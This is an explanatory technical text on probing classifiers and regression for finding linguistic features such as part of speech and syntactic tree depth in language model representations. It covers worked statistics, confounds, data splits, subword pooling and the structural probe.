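# Probing classifiers and regression slopes for finding linguistic features in language model representations

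## Representations, linguistic features and probes

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, usually the next word in a sequence. Probing tests whether the numbers the model computes when making a prediction contain grammatical information, even though nobody gives the model a grammar. A researcher runs sentences through the model, records the numbers, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a linguistic property of the sentence from them, such as whether a word is a noun or whether one clause sits inside another. Researchers also use regression slopes and correlations to rank linguistic features by how closely the model's numbers follow them, and to rank the numbers themselves.

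Much of this research responds to a dispute about what language models learn. Emily Bender and others have argued that the models only pick up which tokens tend to occur together, as López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues recount in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (2025). Probing is one way to look inside a model for something more general.

### From a sentence to vectors

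Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a network design from 2017. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of identically structured layers. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which dominates the probing literature, has twelve layers in its standard version. Inside a layer, an attention step mixes information from the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Each layer outputs one vector per token.

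In BERT, each token can attend to the whole sentence, whereas in GPT-type models a token can attend only to itself and the tokens to its left, so a word's vector contains no information from the words after it.

A representation is the vector of activations that a model produces for a token or sentence at a given layer. A unit, which many papers call a neuron, is one coordinate of that vector. In *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara write the output of layer l as a table with one row per token and one column per unit. If each of the eight words in their example sentence, "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping", is one token, a model with 12 layers and 768 units per layer produces 96 vectors for the sentence, or 73,728 numbers.

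Older methods such as Word2Vec gave each word a single fixed vector, which Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, calls "static", so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A Transformer's vectors change with the context. Some features belong to a whole sentence, and for those a researcher needs one vector per sentence. Two common ways to get it are averaging the token vectors and taking the largest value of each unit across the tokens.

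### Two linguistic features

A linguistic feature is a property of a word or sentence that an annotator or a program can label. Part of speech is a categorical feature whose labels have no order. In "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air", an example that Rocchetti and Ferrara borrow, "cucumber" has the label NN, for singular noun.

Syntactic tree depth is a quantity computed from a sentence's parse tree. A parser builds this tree by dividing the sentence into phrases, and those into smaller phrases, down to single words. The root of the tree is the whole sentence. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) defines depth as the longest path from the root to any word. A long sentence can have a low depth. One of the paper's sentences has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5, because its opening phrases ("But right now, for the time being")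 and its list of subjects ("my past, my fears, and my thoughts") add words without deep nesting.

Depth is a whole number, but it has an order and a scale, so a regression can treat it as continuous. Conneau and colleagues instead sorted sentences into eight classes, for depths 5 to 12. This discards some information, because a classifier is penalized equally for confusing 5 with 6 and for confusing 5 with 12. Some studies predict the depth of a single word, which is its distance from the root.

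### The probe

In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a language model f represents an input text x at layer l as fₗ(x), and a probe g maps that representation to a predicted label ẑ. The researcher trains g on pairs (x, z), where z is the true label, and keeps the pretrained weights of f fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature in many places without changing it.

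Their probe is about as simple as a classifier gets:

g(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the representation, and W holds one row of weights for each class. With 17 part-of-speech tags and 768 units, W has 17 rows of 768 weights. To get the score for a tag, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching weight in that tag's row, adds the results, and then adds the tag's constant from the vector b. The softmax function turns the 17 scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and training adjusts the 13,073 numbers in W and b to put high probability on the correct tags. Alain and Bengio point out that this training problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

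For tree depth, the counterpart is a linear regression, ẑ = w·h + b, with one weight per unit. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared differences between predicted and true depths.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit the peculiarities of its training examples, so its score on those examples shows little. Researchers therefore split the data. Conneau and colleagues used 100,000 sentences to train each probe, 10,000 for validation (choosing settings such as the size of the probe) and 10,000 for the final test. The validation and test sentences are called held-out data because the probe never trains on them.

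Held-out data is data that the probe was not trained on, though the language model may have been. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, drew all their probing sentences from the sentence encoders' training text to test the encoders on what were presumably their best representations. A probe can also score well on held-out data by learning which words are usually nouns, if the same words occur in both parts of the data. Control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, help to expose this weakness.

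### Slope, correlation and R²

The following example illustrates the statistics with invented numbers. It gives the tree depths of five sentences and the activation of one model unit on each.

| Sentence | Tree depth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 |
| B | 6 | 0.2 |
| C | 7 | 0.3 |
| D | 8 | 0.5 |
| E | 9 | 0.9 |

Linear regression finds the straight line with the smallest total squared error. For predicting depth from activation, the line is

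depth = 5.1 + 4.75 × activation

The slope is 4.75, so predicted depth increases by 4.75 levels when the activation increases by 1. An activation 0.1 higher corresponds to a prediction about half a level deeper.

A slope depends on the scale of measurement. Multiplying every activation by ten lowers the slope to 0.475, although the fit is exactly as good as before. Pearson correlation does not depend on scale. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Its numerator is the sum, over all sentences, of the product of the two values' differences from their column means (1.9 here). Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two columns' summed squared differences, √(10 × 0.4) = 2. The correlation is therefore 0.95. With only one predictor, the standardised slope, which is the slope after scaling every variable to a standard deviation of 1, is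 also 0.95.

Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks instead of values. The five sentences have the same order by activation as by depth, so the Spearman correlation is exactly 1. The Pearson correlation is lower because the activations rise faster at greater depths, so the relationship is not a straight line.

R² is the share of variance that a regression explains. Predicting the mean depth, 7, for every sentence gives a total squared error of 10. The regression line's total is 0.975, so R² = 1 − 0.975/10, or about 0.90. With one predictor and a line fitted to the same data, R² equals the square of the Pearson correlation and cannot be negative. R² can fall below zero on held-out data, however. Suppose two new sentences have depths 6 and 8 and activations 0.6 and 0.2. The line predicts 7.95 and 6.05, which is worse than predicting 7 for both, and R² is about −2.8.

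### Decoding and encoding

The regression above is a decoding regression, which predicts the feature from the activation. An encoding regression predicts the activation from the feature. For the same five sentences, its slope is 0.19, so each extra level of depth goes with an activation 0.19 higher. This is not the reciprocal of the decoding slope (1/4.75 ≈ 0.21), because the two slopes are reciprocals only when the points lie exactly on a line. The product of the two slopes is R².

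When a layer has hundreds of units, it matters whether a regression predicts the feature from the activations (decoding) or the activations from the feature (encoding). With one unit and one feature the choice hardly matters, since R² is the same both ways. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that a decoder shows whether the activations predict a feature, regardless of what else varies in them, while an encoder shows how much of the variation in the activations the feature accounts for. A decoding regression can therefore recover tree depth almost perfectly from a layer in which depth explains a tiny share of the total variance, because it needs only some combination of units that tracks depth and can give everything else a weight near zero.

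Ivanova and colleagues prefer the encoding direction for comparing two sets of features, because both sets may be equally easy to decode even when one explains far more of the layer's activity. They warn that the comparison gives little insight into the model when one set is much richer than the other. A set that lists every letter of every word, for example, would almost certainly beat a set of syntactic labels for that reason alone. They also count encoders as probes, but the great majority of probes for neural networks have been decoders, and "probe" usually means a decoder.

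### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain recordings in the early 2000s, well before anyone did the same with language models. In language processing, Belinkov traces the idea to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on static word vectors to predict morphological, syntactic and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio proposed their "probes" in 2016 for image models. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The training objective did not require the intermediate layers to improve step by step.

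Researchers also began probing sentence representations in the same year. Shi, Padhi and Knight classified the hidden states of a translation system to test how much syntax it had learned. Adi and colleagues tested for three basic properties of a sentence: its length, the words in it and their order. Conneau and colleagues then built ten tasks, including predicting sentence length, tree depth and whether the two halves of a sentence had been swapped, and released the data.

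López-Otal and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Manning with prompting the wave of studies on Transformers. Hewitt and Manning used BERT's vectors to recover the depth of each word and the distance between pairs of words in the parse tree. In March 2022, the journal *Computational Linguistics* published Belinkov's critical survey of the growing body of work and the doubts about it. The 2025 review by López-Otal and colleagues covers 160 studies published between 2018 and October 2024. Around 120 of them use probes (the review's text gives 122, its tabulation 117).

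Of the 160 studies, 145 include English and 122 include single-language versions of BERT. GPT-2 appears in 13, and Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, in none. The reviewers' selection rules explain part of this imbalance. They excluded fine-tuned models and chatbots, as well as papers with fewer than three citations, which works against the newest research. They also blame the size of recent models and some companies' refusal to release the weights, which are needed to record activations. As a result, most of the review's findings about probing concern a type of model that has since become less popular.

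### Predicted, computed, used

Belinkov complains that authors describe a probe's success with words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability", often without defining them. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish three claims: that a probe can predict the feature from the representation, that the model computed the feature, and that the model uses it.

On its own, a good held-out score supports only the claim that a probe can predict the feature from the representation. A feature can be predictable even if nothing computed it. Adi and colleagues, for example, represented each sentence by the plain average of its word vectors, a method with no mechanism for counting, and trained a probe to sort the sentences into eight bands of length. The probe was right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. When they replaced every word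 with a random one, accuracy dropped only slightly, so the probe was not relying mainly on words typical of long sentences. It probably succeeded because word vectors scatter roughly around zero, so the more of them are averaged, the more they cancel out and the shorter the average vector becomes. If the vectors were independent, the average of sixteen would be about half as long as the average of four.

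Decoding a feature from a layer also does not establish that the model computed it, a problem that Ivanova and colleagues relate to "decoding from the retina" in neuroscience. An unrestricted decoder could in principle identify objects from activity in the retina, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Similarly, each layer of a model takes its input from the one before, so a layer as a whole cannot contain information about the sentence that the previous layer lacked (the data processing inequality). If a sufficiently powerful probe can read a feature from layer 10, another could read it from layer 1, or from the text. This limit does not apply to a single token's vector, which can gain information from neighbouring tokens through attention.

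The layers can change the form of the information. Alain and Bengio print the raw bytes of an image file next to the photograph of a lion that the bytes encode. The bytes contain at least as much information as the photograph, but people can recognize the lion only in the photograph. Evidence that a model computed a feature therefore has to be comparative. A simple probe should do better on the representation than on earlier layers, on the bare text, or on the same network with random weights.

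A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the feature, because the probe is trained afterwards on recorded activations and the model's own predictions play no part in its score. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property was useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it. A linear probe may also miss a feature that the model uses. Most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, as Ivanova and colleagues note, so later layers may use information that a linear probe cannot detect.

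To show that a model uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene by changing the representation and measuring the effect on the model's output. Even a successful intervention does not show where the model processes the feature. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would hurt the model's performance even if the layers that process parts of speech came several steps later.

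## Choosing the feature and building the labelled data

A probing experiment needs a question about one feature, such as tree depth, because "Does the model encode syntax?" is too vague to test. The researcher has to decide whether each label belongs to a word, a pair of words or a sentence, which sentences to sample, and which rival explanation the experiment should rule out. For example, the experiment could use English sentences of 5 to 28 words from books to test whether a linear probe on the average of the token vectors at layer 8 predicts tree depth better than sentence length alone does.

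Choosing which rival explanation to test matters as much as choosing the feature. Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, and language models learn to estimate probability, so a probe for grammaticality might only detect improbable text. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested this on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained some probes on misleading samples, in which the ungrammatical sentences came from the most probable fifth of the data and the grammatical ones from the least probable fifth. If a probe relied on probability, its accuracy on new sentences should have dropped to chance, but average accuracy dropped by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model.

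Li and Kim had less success in ruling out general acceptability, which also depends on whether a sentence is plausible or easy to picture. They counted a probe as successful if it beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by at least five points. Grammaticality probes succeeded in 55.9% of tests on grammaticality data and in 11.2% of tests on data about properties such as plausibility and truth. Li and Kim conclude that their probes mainly detect grammaticality, mixed with other properties. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that its grammaticality probe was much worse than sentence probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones.

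A result may not hold for texts unlike those in the labelled data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. Performance fell by 37.9% on texts from a different corpus, apparently because the probes relied on the texts' language and topic.

### Where the labels come from

A treebank is a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated with parse trees. Universal Dependencies, a family of treebanks in many languages, uses dependency trees, which link words directly to each other. In "the dog sleeps", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" to "sleeps". Treebanks contain real sentences with careful labels, but they are small because annotation is slow. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, had 9,444 training sentences from the English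 Web Treebank after removing those whose words they could not easily align with the models' tokens.

An automatic parser can label as many sentences as a researcher wants, but it makes mistakes. Conneau and colleagues used a parser to label sentences for their tree-depth task, and when one of them checked 200 test sentences by hand, 84% of the labels were correct. A probe can score well by reproducing such mistakes. One of their sentence encoders had learned to output the same parser's trees, and its probe scored 95.1% on whether the subject was singular or plural, although only 88% of the checked labels for that task were correct.

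Sentences generated from templates don't need annotation. A program fills the slots of a pattern such as "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", so the researcher knows the label in advance and controls the length and vocabulary. Many template datasets consist of minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only as much as the feature requires, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark, has 67 datasets of 1,000 pairs each.

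Minimal pairs hold the topic and most of the words constant. They also allow a check, because the two sentences are equally grammatical until they diverge. Li and Kim trained probes on the token just before that point and found no signal beyond noise. The main drawback of templates is that the sentences are repetitive and may not resemble ordinary text.

Some features can't be labelled by a program applying a rule, so researchers ask people to rate them. For example, people can rate how difficult a word is or how easily a sentence brings an image to mind. The average rating is a number on a scale, which suits regression. But a word rated in isolation has the same rating in every sentence, so a probe can succeed by identifying the word and matching it to its rating.

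### The range of features in Holmes

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, in *Holmes*, surveyed 274 probing studies and found 289 different tasks and 161 models, but little overlap between them. Even part of speech, the most popular task, had results for only 23% of the models. They then assembled a benchmark of 208 English datasets covering 66 linguistic phenomena. They took the labels from treebanks, from BLiMP and from more specialised collections on subjects such as negation, rhetorical structure and word complexity. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), which uses a smaller version called FlashHolmes, gives this breakdown:

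| Type | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Whether subject and verb agree |
| Syntax | 75 | Which kind of phrase a group of words forms |
| Semantics | 67 | Who did what to whom |
| Discourse | 28 | Which expressions refer to the same thing |
| Reasoning | 19 | Whether two sentences, one with a negation, mean the same |

The boundaries between the types are partly a matter of convention. Waldis and colleagues count the tense of the main clause as semantics because Conneau and colleagues did, but say that a test for wrongly formed tenses would belong to syntax.

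Across 59 models, linear probes on the last layer did better on morphology and syntax than on the other three types. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, BERT-type models won 52% of their comparisons with other models on average, and GPT-type models won 21%. Waldis and colleagues suggest that GPT-type models do worse because each word's vector contains no information from the words to its right. Using only the last layer may also understate features that are easier to read from earlier layers.

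### Length, frequency, position and wording

A confound is a variable that correlates with the feature and could explain the result. Sentence length is the obvious confound for tree depth, because deep trees need many words. Conneau and colleagues chose their sentences so that depth and length were no longer correlated. A classifier given only the length then scored 18.1%, barely more than the 17.9% for always guessing the most common depth. However, the resulting sample no longer resembles ordinary text, where longer sentences usually have deeper trees, and researchers have to discard many sentences to build it. They can instead keep the natural sample and either adjust for length statistically or report a length-only baseline, as in one ranking of 68 features.

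In another of their tasks, a probe had to detect whether someone had replaced a noun or verb in the sentence with another. A random replacement often creates a rare pair of neighbouring words, so simple counts could reveal it. Conneau and colleagues therefore chose replacements that formed pairs about as frequent as the original ones. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs then scored 39.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. However, replacements that fit their neighbours sometimes make a good sentence, such as one in which a man pulls out a "large round onion" instead of a "cork". Human judges scored only 81.2%.

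The replaced word could be anywhere in the sentence, so its position was uninformative. Position is much harder to remove from parse trees, because word order is part of English grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested a baseline that simply links each word to the next one. The number of steps between each pair of words in its trees had a Spearman correlation of 0.584 with the number in the real trees, although the baseline uses no information about the words themselves. A researcher could match positions by sampling, for instance, only nouns and verbs that occur as the fourth word, but this would discard most of the data and exclude typical uses. For whole trees, a position-only baseline is more practical.

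Template wording is a confound when every example of a class shares a phrase that the probe can detect. To address this, researchers can write several templates and test the probe on one it was not trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) does this for probes that detect an instruction in the model's input. Each of five probes was trained on four wordings and tested on a fifth. At layers 24 and 32, the probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 97.4% of the time, whichever wording was new. At shallower layers, performance depended on the wording, and a single template could not have revealed this. The method requires extra writing and, in this case, five training runs, and it shows only that the probe works on the kinds of wording included.

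Li and Kim applied a broader version of this test to 40 BLiMP datasets, training a probe on each and testing it on all 40. Probes often worked on new grammatical phenomena, but at the end of the sentence they were on average 6.6% more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on. Similar lengths and shared words explained a small part of the variation in accuracy. The probes still did much better than chance after a regression removed that part.

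### Word identity and how to split the data

The most serious confound for word-level features is the word itself. Suppose a dataset contains four nouns (river, kitchen, poet, daughter) and four verbs (eat, arrive, forget, bring), each occurring ten times. The representation has eight units, one for each word. A word's own unit is 1 and the others are 0, so the representation identifies the word but contains nothing about nouns or verbs in general.

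| | Random split of tokens | Split by word type |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 64 occurrences of all eight words | 60 occurrences of six words |
| Test data | 16 occurrences of the same words | 20 occurrences of "daughter" and "bring" |
| Test accuracy (invented example) | 100% | 50% |

With the random split, the probe learns one weight for each word and uses it to recall that word's label. With the split by word type (a distinct word, however often it occurs), the units for "daughter" and "bring" are 0 throughout training, so their weights stay at zero. The probe then gives the same answer for both words and is right half the time.

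Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, found the same effect in a real translation system with a French vocabulary of 30,000 words. They gave a meaningless label to a random half of the words. When the same words appeared in training and testing, a linear probe predicted the label from the static word vectors with 86% accuracy, and a nonlinear one with 98%. They then trained probes on half of the vocabulary and tested them on the other half, repeating this with five random divisions. Probes on the static vectors now predicted tense, number and gender no better than always guessing the most common label, while probes on the vectors that included context still did better than that.

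Context makes memorisation harder but does not prevent it. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures how much memorisation remains when probing a Czech-to-English translation model. The paper divides the training sentences at random into two halves and trains a part-of-speech probe on one half. It then compares the probe's accuracy on words found only in that half with its accuracy on words found only in the other. The random split makes the two groups equally rare on average, whereas comparing familiar and unfamiliar test words would be unfair because unfamiliar words are mostly rare.

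With 50 training sentences and static vectors, a linear probe scored 98.5% on familiar words and 74.3% on unfamiliar ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap shrank from 24 points to about 5. The gap never exceeded 5 points for vectors that included context, and it disappeared for a linear probe with the most training data. The comparison provides little evidence about common words, because they nearly always occur in both halves. A word found in ten training sentences has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring only in the probe's half.

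Splitting by word type loses data when an example involves more than one word. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) studies pairs in which one word may name a category that includes the other, as "animal" includes "cat". Keeping the vocabularies separate meant discarding every pair whose words fell on different sides of the split, which left 28,295 of 70,679 pairs. The validation data also needed its own vocabulary, because otherwise using it to choose settings led to ones that encouraged memorisation.

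Whole sentences cause a similar difficulty, since natural training and test sentences will share words such as "the" and "of". Researchers can separate only the words that carry the label, but other words may still reveal the answer. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, no main verb form appeared in both training and test data. A classifier that used only word counts still scored 77.7%, against 50% for guessing. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so those verbs were good clues.

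Li and Kim instead removed word identity from the vectors. For each token, they averaged its vectors across sentences and subtracted that average from each vector. This keeps all the sentences, but it also removes anything constant across a word's uses, including information that the word is nearly always a noun. The method suits features that depend on context, such as grammaticality, but would be a poor choice for features of the word itself.

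### Jabberwocky sentences

A word's meaning can also reveal grammatical structure. In a sentence containing "dog", "chased" and "cat", a probe might predict which words are grammatically linked based only on the association between dogs and chasing. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested for this with nonsense sentences, which they called "Jabberwocky" sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem.

They took invented English-looking words from a database, selected ones that earlier research had checked for plausibility, and added regular endings such as the plural -s. In the treebank's test sentences, they replaced real words with random invented ones of the same part of speech and grammatical form, which left the parse trees unchanged. They trained probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT), and tested them on both ordinary and nonsense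 sentences.

One probe, the perceptron probe, predicted which words the tree links directly. The share of links it found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models on nonsense sentences. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline made of static word vectors and position information.

The other, the structural probe, predicted the number of steps between words in the tree. The baseline here gave every sentence of a given length the same typical tree. BERT's lead over this baseline in Spearman correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for a tree that links each word to the next.

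The experiment shows that probes trained on ordinary text use meaning to predict syntax, so their scores overstate how much syntax they have found. It does not show that the models lack syntactic information. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say the drop may reflect a weakness in the probes. They say a fair test would also require training the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this.

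Tokenisation may also have contributed. When a tokeniser split a word into pieces, the probe received only the first piece's vector. Tokenisers probably split invented words more often than real ones. That would hurt GPT-2 most, because its vector for the first piece contains no information about the pieces that follow, including any grammatical ending.

### How many labelled examples

A linear probe with two classes and 4,096 units has 4,097 parameters. With 4,000 training sentences, it can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Many different sets of parameters fit equally well, and most will do badly on new sentences. Adding training sentences reduces the number of ways to fit the labels by accident.

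Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to calculate how many are enough. They used a textbook result, which says that the accuracy of a trained probe is very likely to be within

√(2 ln(2F/δ) / n)

of the best possible accuracy for that type of probe. Here n is the number of training examples, F is the number of different probes that the computer can represent, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, which they set at one in 100 million. For 4,096 units and a margin of 0.05, they arrived at about 40,000 examples.

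This figure is wrong because Zhu and colleagues calculated F by multiplying 2³² by 4,097. Each of the 4,097 weights can take 2³² values, so F should be 2³² raised to the power 4,097. With the correct F, the formula gives about 73 million examples. Probes work with far fewer in practice, so the guarantee is too conservative to help in planning a dataset.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments are a better guide to how many test sentences are needed. They measured how often a statistical test would detect a difference between two probes, and considered 80% of the time sufficient. BERT was only a few points better than averaged static vectors at distinguishing past from present tense. Detecting that difference took 4,096 test sentences, and 1,024 were too few. But 256 were enough to detect a difference of around 13 points between BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text. Zhu and colleagues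 recommend starting with a small pilot study and treating a difference near zero as a sign that more data may not help.

The number of sentences can exaggerate how much evidence there is. If the label depends only on the word type, a hundred sentences containing the same word are closer to one example than to a hundred. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) used many sentences but only 28 idiomatic phrases, so the score from a single split could have been unusually high or low by chance. It therefore repeated the test, each time holding out a different random set of seven phrases.

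## Extracting activations and training the probe

Once the sentences have labels, the researcher runs each one through the frozen model and saves the activations in a table with one column per unit. The researcher then reduces each word or sentence to a single vector, standardises the units, trains probes with several penalty strengths, uses the validation data to choose among them, and scores the chosen probe once on the test data.

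### Which layer

One pass through the model computes every layer's activations, so a researcher can train a separate probe on each layer and report all the scores. The final layer is a poor default for a researcher who probes only one. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites a comparison on 32 tasks in which intermediate layers often outperformed the final one.

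Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, chose a layer by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by the probe's validation accuracy A at each layer i:

Σ i·A(i) / Σ A(i)

The average layer number, weighted by accuracy, was close to 6 for almost every task, so they used layer 6. But this formula gives about 6 for nearly any twelve-layer model. If accuracy rose steadily from 60% at layer 0 (the lookup table) to 90% at layer 12, the weighted average would be 6.5, even though layer 12 would be the best. Taking the layer with the highest validation accuracy is safer.

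### Words in several pieces

A treebank labels whole words, but the tokeniser may split a word into pieces, each with its own vector. How often this happens depends on the language and the tokeniser. Ács and colleagues found that multilingual BERT split 14% of the English words and 67% of the Finnish words in their data. Li and Subramani (2025) report in *Model Internal Sleuthing* that BERT split 7% of the English words in their data and GPT-2 split 42%.

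A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which piece of a word it uses. Ács and colleagues trained probes to identify the case of Finnish nouns, which the word's ending usually shows. At layer 6 of multilingual BERT, a probe on the first piece was right 33.0% of the time, and a probe on the last piece was right 90.7% of the time. The last piece gave higher accuracy on all their tasks about word forms except Arabic noun case. The gap was largest in the lower layers, presumably because attention has had less opportunity to copy information between pieces by then.

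Averaging the pieces is a common compromise, but it can lose information. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports mean accuracies of 82.6% using the last piece and 75.3% using the average of the pieces in the multilingual model mT5. The gap was about as large in ByT5, which splits text into bytes.

Ács and colleagues got their best results on word forms with a small network that learned how much weight to give each piece of a word. It gave the last piece the highest weight for more than 80% of words, so using the last piece alone is a reasonable default for features that word endings mark. They had no data from a language that relies mainly on prefixes.

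### One vector for a sentence

In a GPT-type model, only the last token can attend to the whole sentence. If the tokeniser begins every sentence with the same start marker, the first token is useless because its vector is always identical. The main candidates for representing the sentence are therefore the last token's vector and the average of all the vectors, although *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 options, including an average over only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

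The model learned to use the last token's vector to predict the next word, not to summarise the sentence. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) calls this vector a bottleneck and argues that averaging across tokens is more robust because it depends less on a single position. However, that argument concerns embeddings for comparing texts. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to detect rhetorical questions, and found that averaging gave these probes no advantage over the last token and that performance was less stable.

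Adi and colleagues' experiment showed that averaging also makes sentence length easy to recover from the vector, which is a drawback when the feature is tree depth. The probe should train and predict on the same kind of vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tried training a probe on averaged vectors and scoring each text by its highest-scoring token, but this never beat using the last token.

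### Three probes and their formulas

For a categorical feature, the usual probe is logistic regression, the softmax classifier introduced earlier. Training minimises

−(1/n) Σ log p(zᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

The first part is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels zᵢ of the n training examples. The second part is a penalty equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ pushes the weights closer to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data.

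For a continuous feature such as tree depth, ridge regression adds the same penalty to the squared errors and minimises Σ(zᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². Its solution has a closed form:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀz

Here X is the table of activations and z the list of labels, both after subtracting the training means, and I is the identity matrix. With 768 units, the computer solves one system of 768 equations instead of training the probe step by step. If there are fewer examples than units, ordinary regression has infinitely many solutions, but any λ above zero leaves exactly one. Ridge regression can also predict categories if the researcher gives each category its own column of ones and zeros. The probe then predicts the category with the highest output.

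A nonlinear probe usually has one hidden layer:

g(h) = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 768 units, 64 hidden values and 17 part-of-speech tags, this probe has 50,321 parameters, compared with 13,073 for the linear one. Its training problem isn't convex, so the result depends partly on the random starting weights. Ács and colleagues trained each of their probes three times. The extra capacity also makes memorisation easier, so researchers use control tasks to decide how powerful a probe should be.

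### Standardising the units

The effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations. In the invented example of five sentences, the slope for predicting depth from one unit's activation was 1.9/0.4 = 4.75. Ridge regression adds λ to the denominator, so λ = 0.4 halves the slope to 2.375. If every activation were ten times as large, the same λ would lower the slope only from 0.475 (19/40) to 0.470 (19/40.4).

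A penalised probe relies more on units with large variance, whether or not they carry more of the feature. Language models contain some extreme ones, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*. In the final layer of XLNet, a model from 2019, one unit had an average activation of 180. The other 767 had an average of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

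Timkey and van Schijndel studied cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. In layer 11 of XLNet, one unit with extreme activations accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, the similarities calculated without one unit explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant units to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. The extreme activations tended to occur on full stops and on the first token of the input.

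To standardise the units, the researcher subtracts each unit's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

h′ = (h − μ)/σ

After Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the activations, cosine similarity agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer, except the early layers of BERT. Earlier work had found that the last layers represented word meaning poorly, but standardising largely removed this decline. They did not test probes. The argument for standardising before probing comes from how the penalty is calculated, but standardising also amplifies units whose small variations are mostly noise.

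The researcher should compute μ and σ from the training data alone and apply the same values to the validation and test data. Otherwise the test sentences influence the training. Including first tokens and full stops in the training sample can greatly increase a unit's σ, because they can produce a few extreme activations.

### Choosing the penalty and testing once

Researchers typically try values of λ such as the powers of ten from 0.01 to 10,000. They train a probe with each value and keep the one that scores best on the validation data. If the best value is the largest or smallest tried, the range was too narrow. The best λ may differ between layers, so each layer needs its own search.

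The test data should not influence these choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that probes on all thirteen layers of a model have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 1,000 sentences. Chance would give each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the thirteen scores would be about 2 points too high on average. The actual overestimate would be smaller because the probes are tested on the same sentences and make many of the same errors.

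### The structural probe

A parse tree relates all the words of a sentence to each other, so a classifier that labels one word at a time cannot recover it directly. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained a probe to predict the distance between two words, which is the number of links on the path between them in a dependency tree. The probe is a matrix B, and its prediction for words i and j is the squared distance between their vectors after multiplication by B:

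‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to minimise the absolute difference between this number and the true distance, over all pairs of words. Hewitt and Manning divide each sentence's total by the square of its length, because a sentence of n words has n² pairs and long sentences would otherwise dominate.

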